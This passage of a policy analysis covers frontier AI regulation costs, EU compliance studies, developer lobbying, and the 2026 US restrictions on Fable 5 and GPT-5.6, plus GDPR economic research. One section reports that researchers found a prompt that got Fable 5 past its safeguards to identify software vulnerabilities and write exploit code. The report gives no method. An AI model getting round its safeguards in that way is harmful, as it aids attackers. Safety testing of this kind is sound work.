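The state laws set no such level. California treats letting others copy a model as deploying it, so a developer that publishes weights must produce the short report and, if it is a large developer, the summaries of its risk assessments. Incident reporting costs an open-weight developer little and gives the state little information, because the deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident and the developer has no record of what people do with their copies. The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements unless they pose systemic risk. If the Commission ordered a provider to withdraw such a model, the provider could stop offering the download but could not delete the copies people already had.

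Revenue thresholds work poorly for open-weight models. A developer that gives its model away may earn little from it and so have only the lightest duties, even though it cannot withdraw the model after release. Meta is an exception, because its advertising revenue counts toward the threshold. A legislature could close the gap by requiring any developer above the computing threshold to test a model before publishing its weights, whatever the developer's revenue. By The Future Society's figures, this would add about 2% to the cost of an $80 million training run. The case for the requirement is weaker if a similar open model is already available from a country without the rule, since the new release would then add little danger.

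### Studies of small European firms

The three European studies often cited to argue that AI regulation crushes small companies do not measure what it costs a frontier developer to comply with a frontier AI rule.

In 2022 the consultancy Intellera published *The AI Act*, in which Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues estimated what the duties for high-risk systems would cost an imaginary company with 150 employees and €23.2 million in revenue. They first used the method of a study made for the European Commission, which treats the cost of compliance as a fixed proportion of the value of the AI. This gave almost €4 million, or 17.3% of revenue, and the equivalent of 71 full-time staff, more than the company's 50 developers. When they instead added up software subscriptions and the hours needed for each task, the estimate fell to €301,200, or 1.3% of revenue, and 2.75 full-time staff. Including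 help from publicly funded innovation centres reduced the cost to €229,444.

The thirteenfold gap between the two methods is a good reason to distrust cost estimates that scale with market size. The lower figure is more believable, although Pellegrino and colleagues wanted further research to test it against real firms. It is still a serious expense for a company of that size. The figure covers products such as credit scoring and recruitment software under the Commission's 2021 proposal, which did not yet include the current rules for general-purpose models.

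The second study, *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), reports on 15 interviews and a workshop with 15 participants, held in September and October 2025. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned it with support from the German AI Association, a trade body. The interviewees came from start-ups, large firms and civil society groups, and most supported the aims of the EU AI Act. Companies complained of overlapping rules, a disproportionate burden on small firms and dependence on large providers. Some described avoiding high-risk products altogether, and others described "calculated non-compliance". A few saw compliance as a competitive advantage.

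Interviews like these can help explain how a cost arises, for example when investors avoid a start-up because nobody can tell which category its product falls into. The researchers chose participants for variety rather than at random, so the results can't be used to estimate how many firms have the problem. The study covers providers of both general-purpose models and high-risk systems, but most of the specific complaints concern the high-risk rules.

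The third study is the source of a much-quoted figure, that 58% of developers in the EU and UK have delayed launches because of regulation. The polling company TechnoMetrica surveyed more than 1,000 small technology firms online in the EU, the UK and the United States for a trade group, The App Association, which announced the results in *EU-style Tech Regulations Set Back UK and European Startups and SMEs*. TechRound dates the survey to February 2026, but Jones (2025), in *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, covered it on 9 October 2025. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple supplied more than half of the association's funding, and one of the firms quoted in the summary complains about Apple features missing from Europe.

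In the same survey, 44% of American developers also reported delays from regulation, though the United States has no comparable federal AI law. The difference between the two regimes therefore explains at most 14 of the 58 percentage points. Even those 14 points are hard to attribute to the EU AI Act. The association also blames data protection and competition law, and it groups EU firms with British ones, to which the Act applies only if they sell into the EU. The Act's duties for high-risk systems had not yet taken effect, and those for general-purpose models were two months old.

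The survey's estimate that the average firm loses $109,000 to $375,000 a year contains an error. The App Association calculated these losses instead of asking firms about them. To estimate the savings that firms miss while they wait for a new model, it multiplied the median firm's operating expenses, $1.75 million, by the length of the delay and by four fractions: the share of firms that save money with AI (85%), the share that face delays (60%), the share of savings that depend on the delayed model (50%) and the share of the loss that firms cannot work around (70%). For a year's delay, the result is 18% of operating expenses, or $313,000. But the formula omits how much money AI saves, a median of 8.9% of costs in the same survey. Including it reduces the lost savings to about $28,000 and the total loss to between $38,000 and $90,000 a year. For the rest of the estimate, the association assumed,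 without evidence, that firms that lose clients lose 5% to 10% of their revenue.

Moving deadlines have also cost small firms money. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written for privacy professionals, Sharma told small firms that the 2 August 2026 deadline for high-risk systems was unchanged and that they had to prepare at once. EU negotiators then agreed to postpone it. The change took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026). By then, a firm that had followed the advice had already spent money it would have saved by ignoring it.

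### Whether large developers back rules to keep rivals out

Big companies have not consistently supported rules that small rivals could not afford, or resisted exemptions for those rivals, as they would if they wanted regulation as a barrier to entry.

| Company | Supported | Opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | State disclosure laws; a federal power to block releases | A federal override weaker than its own proposal |
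| OpenAI | Licensing in 2023; outside evaluation without a power to block in 2026 | California's SB 1047 |
| Google | Hassabis's standards body, with tests that would become compulsory | California's SB 1047 |
| Meta | The voluntary commitment of 2026 | California's SB 1047; the EU code of practice; new EU digital laws |

SB 1047 does not fit the theory well. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have spared nearly every start-up, yet three of the four companies fought it. The California Legislature's *SB 53*, an analysis for legislators, lists three advocacy groups and no developers as the source of its successor, SB 53. Late amendments cut that bill's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that an earlier draft's requirement for outside audits from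 2030 was also dropped. Both changes made the law cheaper for large companies, and a company that wanted a costly barrier would have had no reason to welcome them.

Anthropic comes closest to fitting the accusation, because it has supported the most regulation. But the state laws it backed put almost all of their cost on companies its size. The Daily Herald reported that concerns from Anthropic and others led Illinois legislators to clarify what an audit should cover and how auditors would protect confidential information. Legislators also postponed the law's main duties by a year.

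The charge is more plausible in a narrower form, that a law requiring developers to publish safety frameworks would give Anthropic an advantage over careless companies of its own size. California's legislators found that the major developers were already publishing such frameworks, though not all in enough detail. Compliance would therefore cost little for a company that already does this well and more for a large competitor that does not. This gives Anthropic a commercial motive to support the law, but the advantage also serves the law's purpose.

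Licensing is the policy that could shut out a newcomer, because an established developer can keep selling its old model while an agency examines the new one. A start-up that spends $1 billion a year and has nothing else to sell would spend about $83 million during each month of waiting, compared with $1.5 million for the tests. Anthropic's current proposal, which includes a spending threshold and a power to block, would cover such a start-up. OpenAI's 2023 request for licensing raised the same problem. Neither proposal proves that the company meant to exclude competitors, since a company that sincerely feared a catastrophe would ask for the same powers. A deadline for the agency's decision would protect start-ups whatever the company's motives, and a large developer's willingness to accept one would be better evidence of those motives than its support for testing.

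## What delay costs, and the release restrictions of 2026

Estimates of direct compliance costs assume that the developer releases its model on schedule. If a review delays the release, the developer loses sales and users have to wait, and even a short delay can cost far more than the tests. In June 2026 the US government held back the release of Anthropic and OpenAI models, so there are now real examples of delay as well as hypothetical ones.

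### Pricing a month's delay

A simple formula gives the developer's cost:

cost of delay = (days added × extra value per day) − value that is only postponed

The days added are the days by which the review delays the release, which may be fewer than the days the review takes. The extra value is what the new model earns beyond what the developer's older models would have earned from the same customers. The last term covers purchases that customers postpone rather than abandon. A bank that wants a model to rewrite its payroll software will probably buy the same work a month later, but a programmer who uses a model every day won't buy twice as much in August because the model was unavailable in July.

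Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth*. That is about $185 million a day. If a new model would add 10% to revenue, each day of delay costs $18.5 million in sales, and a 30-day delay costs about $550 million. This is roughly 370 times the cost of testing and documenting a very large model, which is $1.5 million based on The Future Society's figures.

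The 10% is an assumption, but spending data suggest it is the right order of magnitude. More than two months after its launch, Fable 5, Anthropic's most expensive model, accounted for about 11% of business spending on the company's tools. International Business Times' *Anthropic's Priciest AI Model Struggles for Adoption as Cheaper Rivals Gain Ground* takes that figure from the Financial Times, which used records of 70,000 companies from the payments firm Ramp. Some of that money would otherwise have gone to Anthropic's cheaper models, so Fable 5 added less than 11% to sales.

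Lost revenue also overstates lost profit, because a developer that sells less spends less on computing power to serve customers. If customers postpone a third of the purchases and the developer would have kept 60 cents of each dollar lost on the rest, the 30-day hold costs about $220 million, still about 150 times the direct cost.

A permanent 30-day review would delay every model, but the delays would not accumulate if the developer kept working on the next model during each review, so the tenth model would still be only 30 days late. A developer that released four models a year, each adding 10% to sales, would lose about 3% of its annual revenue, without adjusting for postponed purchases.

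### Testing while other work goes on

After training a model, a developer still has to build safeguards, set up servers and prepare customers. A review that runs at the same time delays the release only by the days it continues after this work is done. The table applies the figure of $18.5 million a day to two lengths of review.

| Length of review | No overlap with other launch work | 20 days' overlap | 30 days' overlap |
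|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $554 million | $185 million | None |
| 45 days | $832 million | $462 million | $277 million |

Developers already overlap the two to some extent. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. The main American testing body is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his AI newsletter essay *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that CAISI's tests of new models have not noticeably slowed releases.

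Testing can only partly overlap with launch preparations. Testers can measure a model's abilities as soon as training ends, but they can't test its safeguards until those are built. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic was still moving staff to double the team working on safeguards. A reviewer who insisted on 30 days with the finished safeguards would probably have delayed the launch.

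### What users lose and outsiders gain

If users would have gained $2 of value beyond the price for every $1 they spent, the $370 million in lost sales in the example would have given them $740 million. Adding the developer's $220 million in lost profit brings the total loss to about $960 million. To break even, the review would have to prevent that much expected harm, for instance by cutting about one percentage point from the chance of a cyberattack that causes $100 billion in damage.

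The total cost is smaller if customers can turn to a rival's model. If Anthropic loses a sale to OpenAI, OpenAI gains the revenue and the customer loses only the difference in quality between the two products. A rule that delayed every developer's next model would remove that alternative, but it would not put any developer at a disadvantage to its rivals.

A delay benefits people who never use the model only if someone uses the time productively. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to its Mythos models so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. A month of such early access protects a hospital better than a month in which only government testers can use the model. When OpenAI later had to restrict one of its models, it complained that the process kept the best tools from cyber defenders as well as ordinary customers.

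### Thirty or 45 days against the lead over China

The AI Safety Board bill that Senator Cruz blocked called for at least 45 days' access before release, compared with 30 days in Trump's executive order. The longer the American lead over Chinese open-weight models, the smaller the share of it that either delay would use up. Abiri cites a performance gap, but it is measured in test scores and does not convert into days. If the lead is six months, a 30-day delay would use up a sixth of it and a 45-day delay a quarter. If the lead is three months, the shares would be a third and a half.

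A review need not shorten American companies' research lead over Chinese ones. While officials test one model, its developer can train the next, and Chinese companies that train their models on an American model's answers also have to wait for its release. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the June restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies win foreign sales. The warning about sales is easier to support, since a foreign customer who cannot buy an American model has a reason to try a Chinese one. Research would suffer, however, if the developer's engineers could not use the new model during the review, because they rely on such models for much of their programming.

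### From a refusal in the spring to an order in June

The restrictions began with Mythos, which Anthropic had announced in April and offered only to its Glasswing partners. Anthropic wanted to add more partners, but the White House refused. Mowshowitz doubted that officials had a clear legal basis for refusing, but Anthropic complied. The refusal also shut out important European firms, for which the European Union had been pressing for access. Neil Chilson thought the decision did little harm in itself but set a worrying precedent, because informal decisions favour well-connected companies.

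The White House then drafted an executive order on reviews before release. Trump called off the first signing because he feared the order would be too burdensome. According to Mowshowitz, in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, Trump signed it on 2 June after one main change, which cut the maximum review time from 90 days to 30. Mowshowitz notes that 90 days is longer than a whole product cycle.

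Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom they choose together with officials. One clause states that the order does not authorise any compulsory licensing or approval.

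The 30 days run before the trusted partners get the model. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives companies that run critical infrastructure as an example of such partners, so the people defending power grids and banks would also wait. The public would wait until after the partners' stage, and the order does not limit how long that stage may last.

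Chilson welcomed the shorter review but pointed out that officials have no deadline for deciding whether the order covers a model or for commenting on the choice of partners. A developer therefore knows the length of the review but not the number of days added, which the formula requires. Dean Ball objected to the secrecy. Most laboratory staff have no security clearance, so researchers might not know whether the order covered the model they were training. He also asked what the intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make a model safer.

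### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to the Atlantic Council, a think tank, the company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everybody.

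The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities when the company tested them. All the models tested could write the exploit code, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

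Anthropic had a stake in that result, but more than one hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same argument in an open letter. If they were right, the order kept very little from attackers, who could have used Moonshot's model instead.

The administration blamed the company. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". David Sacks said that Anthropic had "refused to fix" the weakness. Officials published no description of the threat, so outsiders cannot tell whether they knew of a worse threat than the one in the Amazon report.

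On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. An estimate based on lost days leaves out this burden on users, which continues after the delay ends.

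Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. The two sides negotiated these terms in private, so other developers have little guidance on how to avoid a similar order.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June, but that day it gave access to around 20 companies instead (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)). It said this kind of process should not become the long-term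 default.

The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, so the request delayed it by at least 12 days. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI's consent was hardly voluntary, because the government had shut down a competitor's product two weeks earlier. The think tank regards the Fable 5 order as an implicit threat to every later release.

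Just Security, a law and policy journal, expected courts to block any compulsory permit scheme that lacked a plausible basis in statute. Such rulings would protect only a company that refused to comply and sued. OpenAI agreed to a request, so there was no compulsory order for a court to block.

The framework the executive order called for was ready in early August, but the White House did not publish it. The Blaze (2026), citing Axios, says it covers closed models with dangerous abilities and exempts open-source ones. Officials test each model in a secure environment for 30 days, while the developer's staff can make only limited use of it.

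If the leaks are accurate, limiting staff use would make it harder to overlap the review with other launch work and could slow research on the next model. The exemption for open models would mean that an American company could have to hold a closed model for a month while a Chinese company published the weights of an equally capable one without any review. The US government could not easily compel a Chinese developer to wait, but the exemption apparently applies to American open models too, and nobody can withdraw those after release.

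Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that in October the public still did not know which models the framework covered or who was allowed to read it. It was also unclear whether developers could still share their models with foreign governments. If they could not, Britain's AI Security Institute would be unable to help test the next Fable.

### What the shutdown cost

Nobody has published a measured loss for the Fable 5 shutdown, but Anthropic's revenue allows a rough estimate. Its annual rate was $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July, and the midpoint is about $153 million a day. If Fable 5 would have brought in 11% of that, the 19-day shutdown cost the company about $320 million in Fable 5 sales. If half of those customers used its other models instead, the net loss was about $160 million.

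The company's accounts are too coarse to show a loss of that size. Almost all of the shutdown fell in the second quarter, when revenue rose to more than $11.5 billion from $4.73 billion in the first, according to Fortune (2026). Growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, but Fable 5 was on sale throughout. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to stronger rivals, unpopular versions of Anthropic's Opus models and customers' dislike of Fable's data rules. Anthropic voluntarily keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the safeguards, and admits that this precaution has a real commercial cost.

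Investors had reason to worry about more than 19 days of sales. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compares the forecasting company's predictions from before and after the order:

| Forecast | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue in May 2027 | $93 billion | $93 billion |
| Chance of a stock-market listing before 21 May 2027 | 88% | 78% |
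| Market value 90 days after listing, low end of the range | $750 billion | $627 billion |

FutureSearch did not change its revenue forecast, because it expected most of Anthropic's sales to come from models the order did not restrict. It mainly saw a greater risk of a late listing and a low valuation. After the government lifted the order, the low end of the valuation range recovered to about $720 billion. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had expected in June. These are one company's forecasts and do not measure a loss, but they suggest that investors feared a long or permanent ban more than a short one.

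In its prospectus, Anthropic lists the June restrictions as a business risk and warns that similar actions could recur. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) quotes the company's warning of "significant reputational harm", but gives no figure for the shutdown. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) in June expected foreign customers to move gradually towards models from their own countries. According to the International Business Times, business customers were less worried about new restrictions by late summer and cared more about price and performance.

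Customers' own losses are harder still to estimate. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. Switching off a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would do far more damage. Breaking down Ramp's records by day could give part of the answer, by showing whether Fable 5's customers moved to Anthropic's cheaper models on 13 June, went to OpenAI, or spent less, and how many came back in July.

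### Too much power or too few rules

People who distrust licensing see the events of June as confirmation that a government with access to unreleased models will end up deciding who may release them. The order of 2 June stated that it created no approval requirement, but ten days later the administration took a model off the market. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) recalls an earlier warning that the voluntary programme would in practice be compulsory, and says that the warning proved correct. On this view, a law giving officials explicit power to block models would make such interventions more common.

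Mowshowitz had drawn the opposite lesson in the spring. He argued that opponents of regulation had for years prevented the government from preparing orderly rules, so when Mythos arrived officials had to improvise, and did it badly. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy", in which the White House rejects regulation but intervenes company by company. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more hopeful about the order, arguing that a government test that can detect when a model has become dangerous would be a foundation for workable mandatory rules.

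The lack of rules better explains the particular failures of June. A published procedure could have required reasonable notice, a written reason and a way to appeal, and Anthropic had none of these. Declining to pass a testing law would not have protected the company, since the Commerce Department used export powers it already had.

Orderly rules would not necessarily mean less delay, however. The improvised restrictions lasted 19 days for Fable 5 and at least 12 for GPT-5.6, a total of at least 31 days. A routine 30-day review of each model would have added 60 days if none of it overlapped with other work. Even if 25 of the 30 days overlapped, the review would delay each launch by five days, while an improvised system that shut down one launch in five for 19 days would add an average of 3.8 days per launch. But a planned day of delay does less harm than an unplanned one, because the developer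 can schedule around it and customers have not yet built anything on the model. The delay also depends heavily on the standard a model has to meet. Anthropic argued that if any narrow way around a model's safeguards justified a recall, new releases would stop across the industry.

Two models under one administration are too few to support a general conclusion, and the government's relationship with Anthropic was unusually bad. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and the two were in court. Another developer might have resolved the Amazon report with a phone call. The Center for American Progress concedes that a different administration might have had good reasons to act the same way. No one knows whether the shutdown prevented an attack. The case is also poor evidence about the state laws, which include no power to block models.

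Anthropic has begun drafting a common standard with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating the severity of flaws in a model's safeguards. The standard would score each flaw on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily an attacker could use it and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion if weaker models can do the same. A government could adopt this standard or write a stricter one, and either way developers would know before launch what might get a model recalled.

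The Atlantic Council wants Congress to go further and require a written finding of broad, continuing harm before any agency suspends a model that the public already uses. The agency would have to send the finding to congressional committees within 48 hours, and the suspension would expire after 30 days unless the government produced new evidence. Anthropic's models were back after 19 days, so the 30-day limit would not have helped the company. The requirement for a written finding might have helped, because officials would have had to explain how Fable 5 could help an attacker in ways that Kimi K2.7 could not.

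## What data protection law and the EU AI Act did to investment and start-ups

The laws on frontier models are too new for there to be much evidence of their effects, so people who expect them to drive away investment usually point to Europe. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since May 2018, and economists have measured its effects on venture capital, profits and costs. They found losses, mostly among young and small companies. Research on the EU AI Act has only begun, and the early results conflict.

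### How economists separate a law from everything else

Investment and profits rise and fall for many reasons, so a simple comparison of Europe before and after a law reveals little about the law's effect. Most of the studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change among firms that a law affects with the change among similar firms that it doesn't. Suppose American investors backed 100 French start-ups and 200 Texan ones in the year before a French law, then 90 and 220 in the year after. The Texan number grew by 10%. If the French number would have grown at the same rate without the law, it would have reached 110. The estimated effect of the law is therefore a fall from 110 to 90, or 18%, although the actual number fell by only 10%, from 100 to 90.

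Researchers test that assumption by checking whether the two groups followed similar trends before the law. They also need a comparison group that the law does not affect, which is hard to find because the GDPR and the AI Act both cover foreign companies that sell to Europeans. If an investor turns down a French start-up because of the law and backs a Texan one instead, the method counts the same money twice, as a French loss and as Texan growth.

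An event study uses share prices to estimate how a law affects a company's value. Researchers work out how the company's shares usually move with the market, then look for an unusual move when news of the law arrives. If the shares normally track the market but rise 1% on a day when the market rises 1.5%, the unusual return is minus 0.5%, a loss of $500 million for a company worth $100 billion. The method works only if the news surprised investors and nothing else important happened to the company that day. The result reflects what shareholders expect to gain or lose, and they can gain from a law that hurts their company if it hurts rivals more.

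### American investors in European start-ups

In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) used 97,717 venture deals from 2014 to 2019 to compare start-ups in 24 European countries with start-ups in the American states. After the GDPR took effect, the number of European deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to the American comparison group, and the amount invested fell by 13%. The number of deals led by European investors fell by 13% and the amount invested by 4.5%, but neither change was statistically significant.

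Across the sample, American investors led about 1.5 deals a month in each European country, or some 430 a year in all 24. A fall of 21% is roughly 90 deals a year. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary of the paper, puts the lost American investment at about $1.6 billion a year and notes that the effect weakened over time. Start-ups that depended on data and those that had never raised money before lost the most.

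The likely reason is uncertainty about compliance. No court had yet interpreted the law, so an investor in California had more difficulty than a local one in telling whether a young company in Madrid complied with it. American investors did more of their European deals as junior partners to a European lead investor, and the average distance between a start-up and its lead investor shrank by 14%.

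This shift makes the latest version of the paper harder to interpret. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) kept the title but added another comparison, between industries that rely heavily on personal data and industries that don't. This improves the method because it counts only the extra fall in the data-heavy industries. If Brexit or a weak economy had put Americans off European start-ups in general, both kinds of industry would have suffered. The new method shows a 19.2% relative decline in funding rounds that included American investors and no European ones. But a round also drops out of that count when a European investor joins it, even if the start-up raises all the money it wanted. The 19.2% therefore partly reflects a change in who invests together, and it isn't an estimate of how much funding European start-ups lost.

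The data end in 2019, too early to show whether the Americans came back. The Data Catalyst Institute, a think tank, supported two of the researchers on the 2025 draft.

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, an earlier paper by three of the same economists, found that European technology start-ups raised less money after the law took effect in 2018. The effects were much smaller in the two years between the law's adoption and its taking effect. Investors apparently waited until the rules applied. This matters for the AI Act because researchers have mostly looked for its effects from the day the European Commission proposed it.

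### Profits fell at technology firms, but sales did not

Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, compared companies by how much their industry sold to European consumers. They used accounts from 276,638 firms with patents in 31 countries, and left EU companies out of the main analysis so that Europe's economic ups and downs would not distort it. Across all industries, they found no significant effect on profits or sales. Among technology firms, profits fell by 2.1% and sales did not change.

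The 2.1% loss corresponds to a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to European consumers (a standard deviation is a statistical measure of a typical difference between firms), so the average technology company lost less. Citigroup, which helped to fund the research, summarised an earlier version as showing an 8% fall in profits and a 2% fall in sales for companies that targeted EU markets. The 8% figure still circulates, but the published paper no longer contains it.

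Higher costs explain the lower profits. One-off expenses rose by more than a fifth and the wage bill by about a tenth, while ordinary operating expenses barely moved. Firms also filed more patents for technologies that help with compliance. Frey and Presidente think the damage was temporary, because the effect on profits was no longer statistically significant from 2019. They may be right, but only about 5% of their observations come from 2019, and a smaller sample makes any effect harder to detect. They also don't insist that the GDPR caused the fall, because something else about firms with many European customers could explain the results.

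Firms that bought technology from EU suppliers also saw their profits fall, by a further 2.2% for a comparable increase in exposure, which suggests that the suppliers passed on some of their costs.

### A quarter less data, and slightly higher costs

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses monthly records from one of the world's largest cloud-computing providers, covering 37,304 firms, nearly half of them European. It compares each European firm with American firms in the same industry that had used a similar amount of cloud services before the GDPR. To keep the two groups separate, it excludes multinationals and includes only firms that stored all their data in either Europe or the United States.

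Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than a comparison with American firms implied they would have without the law. The amount they stored may still have grown each year, but by less than it otherwise would have. Part of the 26% gap is an intended effect, because a privacy law is meant to make companies keep less personal data, but the records don't show which data the firms gave up.

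To turn these quantities into costs, Demirer and colleagues examined whether firms can replace data with computing power, and found that they can't do so easily. They then estimated that firms cut back as much as they would have if data had become 22% more expensive on average. But data make up less than a quarter of what firms spend on storing and processing information, and that spending is a small part of their total costs.

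| | Software | Services | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in the cost of data | 28.1% | 20.3% | 15.3% |
| Increase in total production costs | 0.62% | 0.16% | 0.08% |

Across all EU firms in these industries, the increase comes to €18.1 billion a year. A critic of regulation can therefore accurately quote the 26% or the €18.1 billion from this paper, and a supporter can accurately quote the 0.1%. The last row of the table is the most relevant to a manager deciding whether to stay in business.

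The estimates in that row cover only expenses that grow with a firm's activity, so they exclude fixed costs such as a data protection officer's salary. They also exclude products that firms never developed. The sample includes only firms that were already using the cloud steadily two years before the GDPR took effect, so it can't show whether the law stopped people from founding new firms.

### Small firms and concentration

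Small firms generally did worse. Demirer and colleagues found that the cost of data rose less for larger firms. In Frey and Presidente's sample, profits fell about two percentage points more at firms with a below-average number of employees, and they fell at firms with few assets but not at those with many. But Frey and Presidente found no difference when they measured size by sales, and their data contain too many large companies to establish whether smaller firms lost more.

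Website traffic shows a similar pattern. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) covers 6,387 websites in 24 industries. Weekly visits were 4.9% lower three months after the law took effect and 10% lower after 18 months. The smallest sites were among those that lost the most, but nearly a quarter of all the sites had significantly more traffic. Frey and Presidente point out that studies like this could overstate the loss, because visits by people who refuse tracking may go unrecorded.

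Under a privacy law, large companies can spread fixed costs over more customers, and they also get consent more easily because people already know them. Other studies cited by Frey and Presidente found that websites shared data with fewer outside companies after the GDPR, which left the market for web technology more concentrated, though one of those studies found that the effects were short-lived. Another study they cite found that developers offered fewer apps on Google Play.

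The GDPR has no general exemption for companies with modest revenue. A quarter of the published fines that Demirer and colleagues collected were below €2,000 and went to small businesses. The harm the GDPR did to small firms is therefore a good argument for a revenue threshold. The American frontier laws already have one, so this harm is a poor argument against them. It is a stronger argument against the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems.

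These economists measured the GDPR's costs, but none of them put a value on the privacy that Europeans gained. A reader who thinks that privacy is worth a 0.6% rise in software costs could accept all their results and still support the law.

### Share prices when the AI Act was proposed

*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation*, an International Monetary Fund working paper of August 2026, is an event study of the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act. It found that shares did better around the announcement if the company had a large presence in the EU and was quickly hiring AI staff. The difference was greater for companies involved in high-risk AI and for those with experience of complying with earlier rules. Neither company size nor lobbying explained it.

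The paper argues that knowing how to deal with European regulators is an asset, and that a new law makes it more valuable. As evidence, it reports that such companies later earned a larger share of their revenue in the EU when their competitors were less established there. These findings contradict the claim that investors saw the AI Act as bad for every company it would cover, but they also fit the older complaint by opponents of regulation that rules protect established firms, since newcomers have no experience with European regulators.

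The result compares companies with one another, so it doesn't show that the proposal raised share prices overall. Experienced companies may have lost less than the rest. An event study also can't include companies without listed shares, which excludes start-ups and, in 2021, OpenAI and Anthropic. The proposal did not yet contain the rules for general-purpose models.

### Fewer start-ups, or no change

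Two students in Milan tested the effect on new companies in an engineering thesis of December 2025. Using data on more than 55,000 AI start-ups from Crunchbase, a database of young companies, they compared the EU with the United States before and after April 2021, over the period 2005 to 2023. The number of new AI start-ups in the EU fell significantly relative to the American number. The result held when they included the rest of the world and controlled for the GDPR, which they estimated had only a slight and temporary effect on the founding of AI companies.

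This is the most direct evidence that the AI Act discouraged entrepreneurs, but it comes from a thesis that has not been through journal peer review. OpenAI also released ChatGPT in November 2022, in the middle of the period after the proposal, and the boom that followed was centred on American companies. If Americans founded more AI start-ups because of ChatGPT, the European number would have fallen relative to the American one even without a new law. In addition, databases like Crunchbase tend to add young companies late, often when they first raise money. If European start-ups take longer to appear than American ones, the European figures for the most recent years will look worse than they should.

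A further comparison, between types of AI start-up, could deal with both problems. The 2021 proposal placed most of its burden on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and very little on uses such as video games. If the proposal caused the decline, European start-ups should have become rarer in the high-risk fields but not in video games. A similar fall in both would suggest another cause.

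Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, studied medical AI, a high-risk field. They tracked regulatory approvals of medical devices that use AI, new patents, and venture funding for AI health companies over six years, and found no lasting, statistically significant change after the Act was announced. The one exception was in OECD data, where average values differed between EU and non-EU countries. That difference might have existed before the announcement, so it is weak evidence of an effect.

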